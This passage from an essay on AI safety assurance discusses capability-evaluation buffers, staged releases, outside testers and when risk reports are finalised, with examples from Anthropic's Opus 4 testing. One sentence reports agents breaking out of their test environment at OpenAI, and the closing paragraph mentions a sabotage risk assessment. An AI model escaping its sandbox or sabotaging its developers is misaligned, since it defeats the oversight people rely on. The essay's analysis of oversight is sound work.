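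The buffer has to allow for better elicitation and for progress before the next test. Suppose that better tools could raise a model's result by half, that abilities double every six months, and that the developer tests every three months. The true level could then reach

$$1.5 \times 2^{3/6} \approx 2.1$$

times the measured one before anyone tests again. The developer should act once a test shows a little under half of the dangerous level.

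The hard part of calculating a buffer is knowing what to include. A different scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's best result on one programming task, enough on its own to use up the whole buffer. Israelsen and colleagues describe the engineers' rule that confidence in a design should grow with its margin and shrink with the uncertainty. By that rule, a developer that has just been surprised by a result should widen its buffers, even though that is when its models are likely to be close to the capability threshold and the commercial cost of wider buffers is highest.

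Judging a model by its most worrying test result helps a little. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4 during training, including some without safety training, and gave its decision-makers the scores from all of them. Different versions did best at different things, so testing only the final one might have missed something. But no safety buffer helps with an ability that nobody is measuring, and a wide one will sometimes delay a harmless and useful model.

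### Releasing in stages

A staged release can reveal a fault that nobody has thought to test for. Suppose a model has a harmful fault that appears once in 10,000 uses. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, the first million uses will produce about 100 incidents. The developer could instead allow 1,000 uses, then another 10,000, then another 100,000, and stop at the end of any stage in which the fault has appeared.

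| Stage | Uses in the stage | Chance of reaching it without an incident | Expected incidents if it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 90% | 1 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 33% | 10 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives about 4.3 incidents. Most of those come from the third stage, because the fault has a one in three chance of staying hidden until then. Smaller steps would reduce the number further but take longer.

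This works only if somebody notices the first incident and has the authority to stop. At OpenAI, staff saw agents breaking out of their test environment weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the tests continued. The early users also have to resemble the later ones. A company that tries its recruitment software only on domestic applicants won't learn how the software handles foreign certificates, however slowly it proceeds.

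Delaying a good medical system harms the people who could have benefited from it sooner. A slow developer may also lose customers to a faster one, which is as much a reason for rules that apply to all developers as it is for speed. A staged release offers little protection against a disaster that needs to happen only once. It is also little use for a model whose weights the developer publishes, because nobody can recall the copies.

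### Testing by outsiders

A developer can also ask outsiders to look for what it has missed. For Opus 4, Deloitte supplied biosecurity specialists, and the research organisation SecureBio provided some of the virology tests. Anthropic left all nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff have knowledge of weapons that a software company shouldn't have. The agency gives Anthropic only high-level results, which Anthropic doesn't publish. This secrecy is sensible, but it means the public has to trust both organisations.

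Outside reviewers add little if they use the developer's own tests, tools and instructions. They usually need the developer's permission to see unpublished evidence, and those who depend on the developer for access or fees have a reason to soften their criticism. METR's blunt criticism of the Opus 4.6 survey shows that outside reviewers can still object.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision about which protections Opus 4 needed. An internal team was assigned to criticise the test results, and outside experts gave their views, but none of them had a veto. An evaluator with the power to block a release would be a stronger safeguard, but it would also block some releases by mistake.

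The timing of an assessment also matters. In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) assessed whether Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions, and published METR's review alongside it, with some text removed. Anthropic finalised the report on 26 October 2025, five months after customers began using the model.
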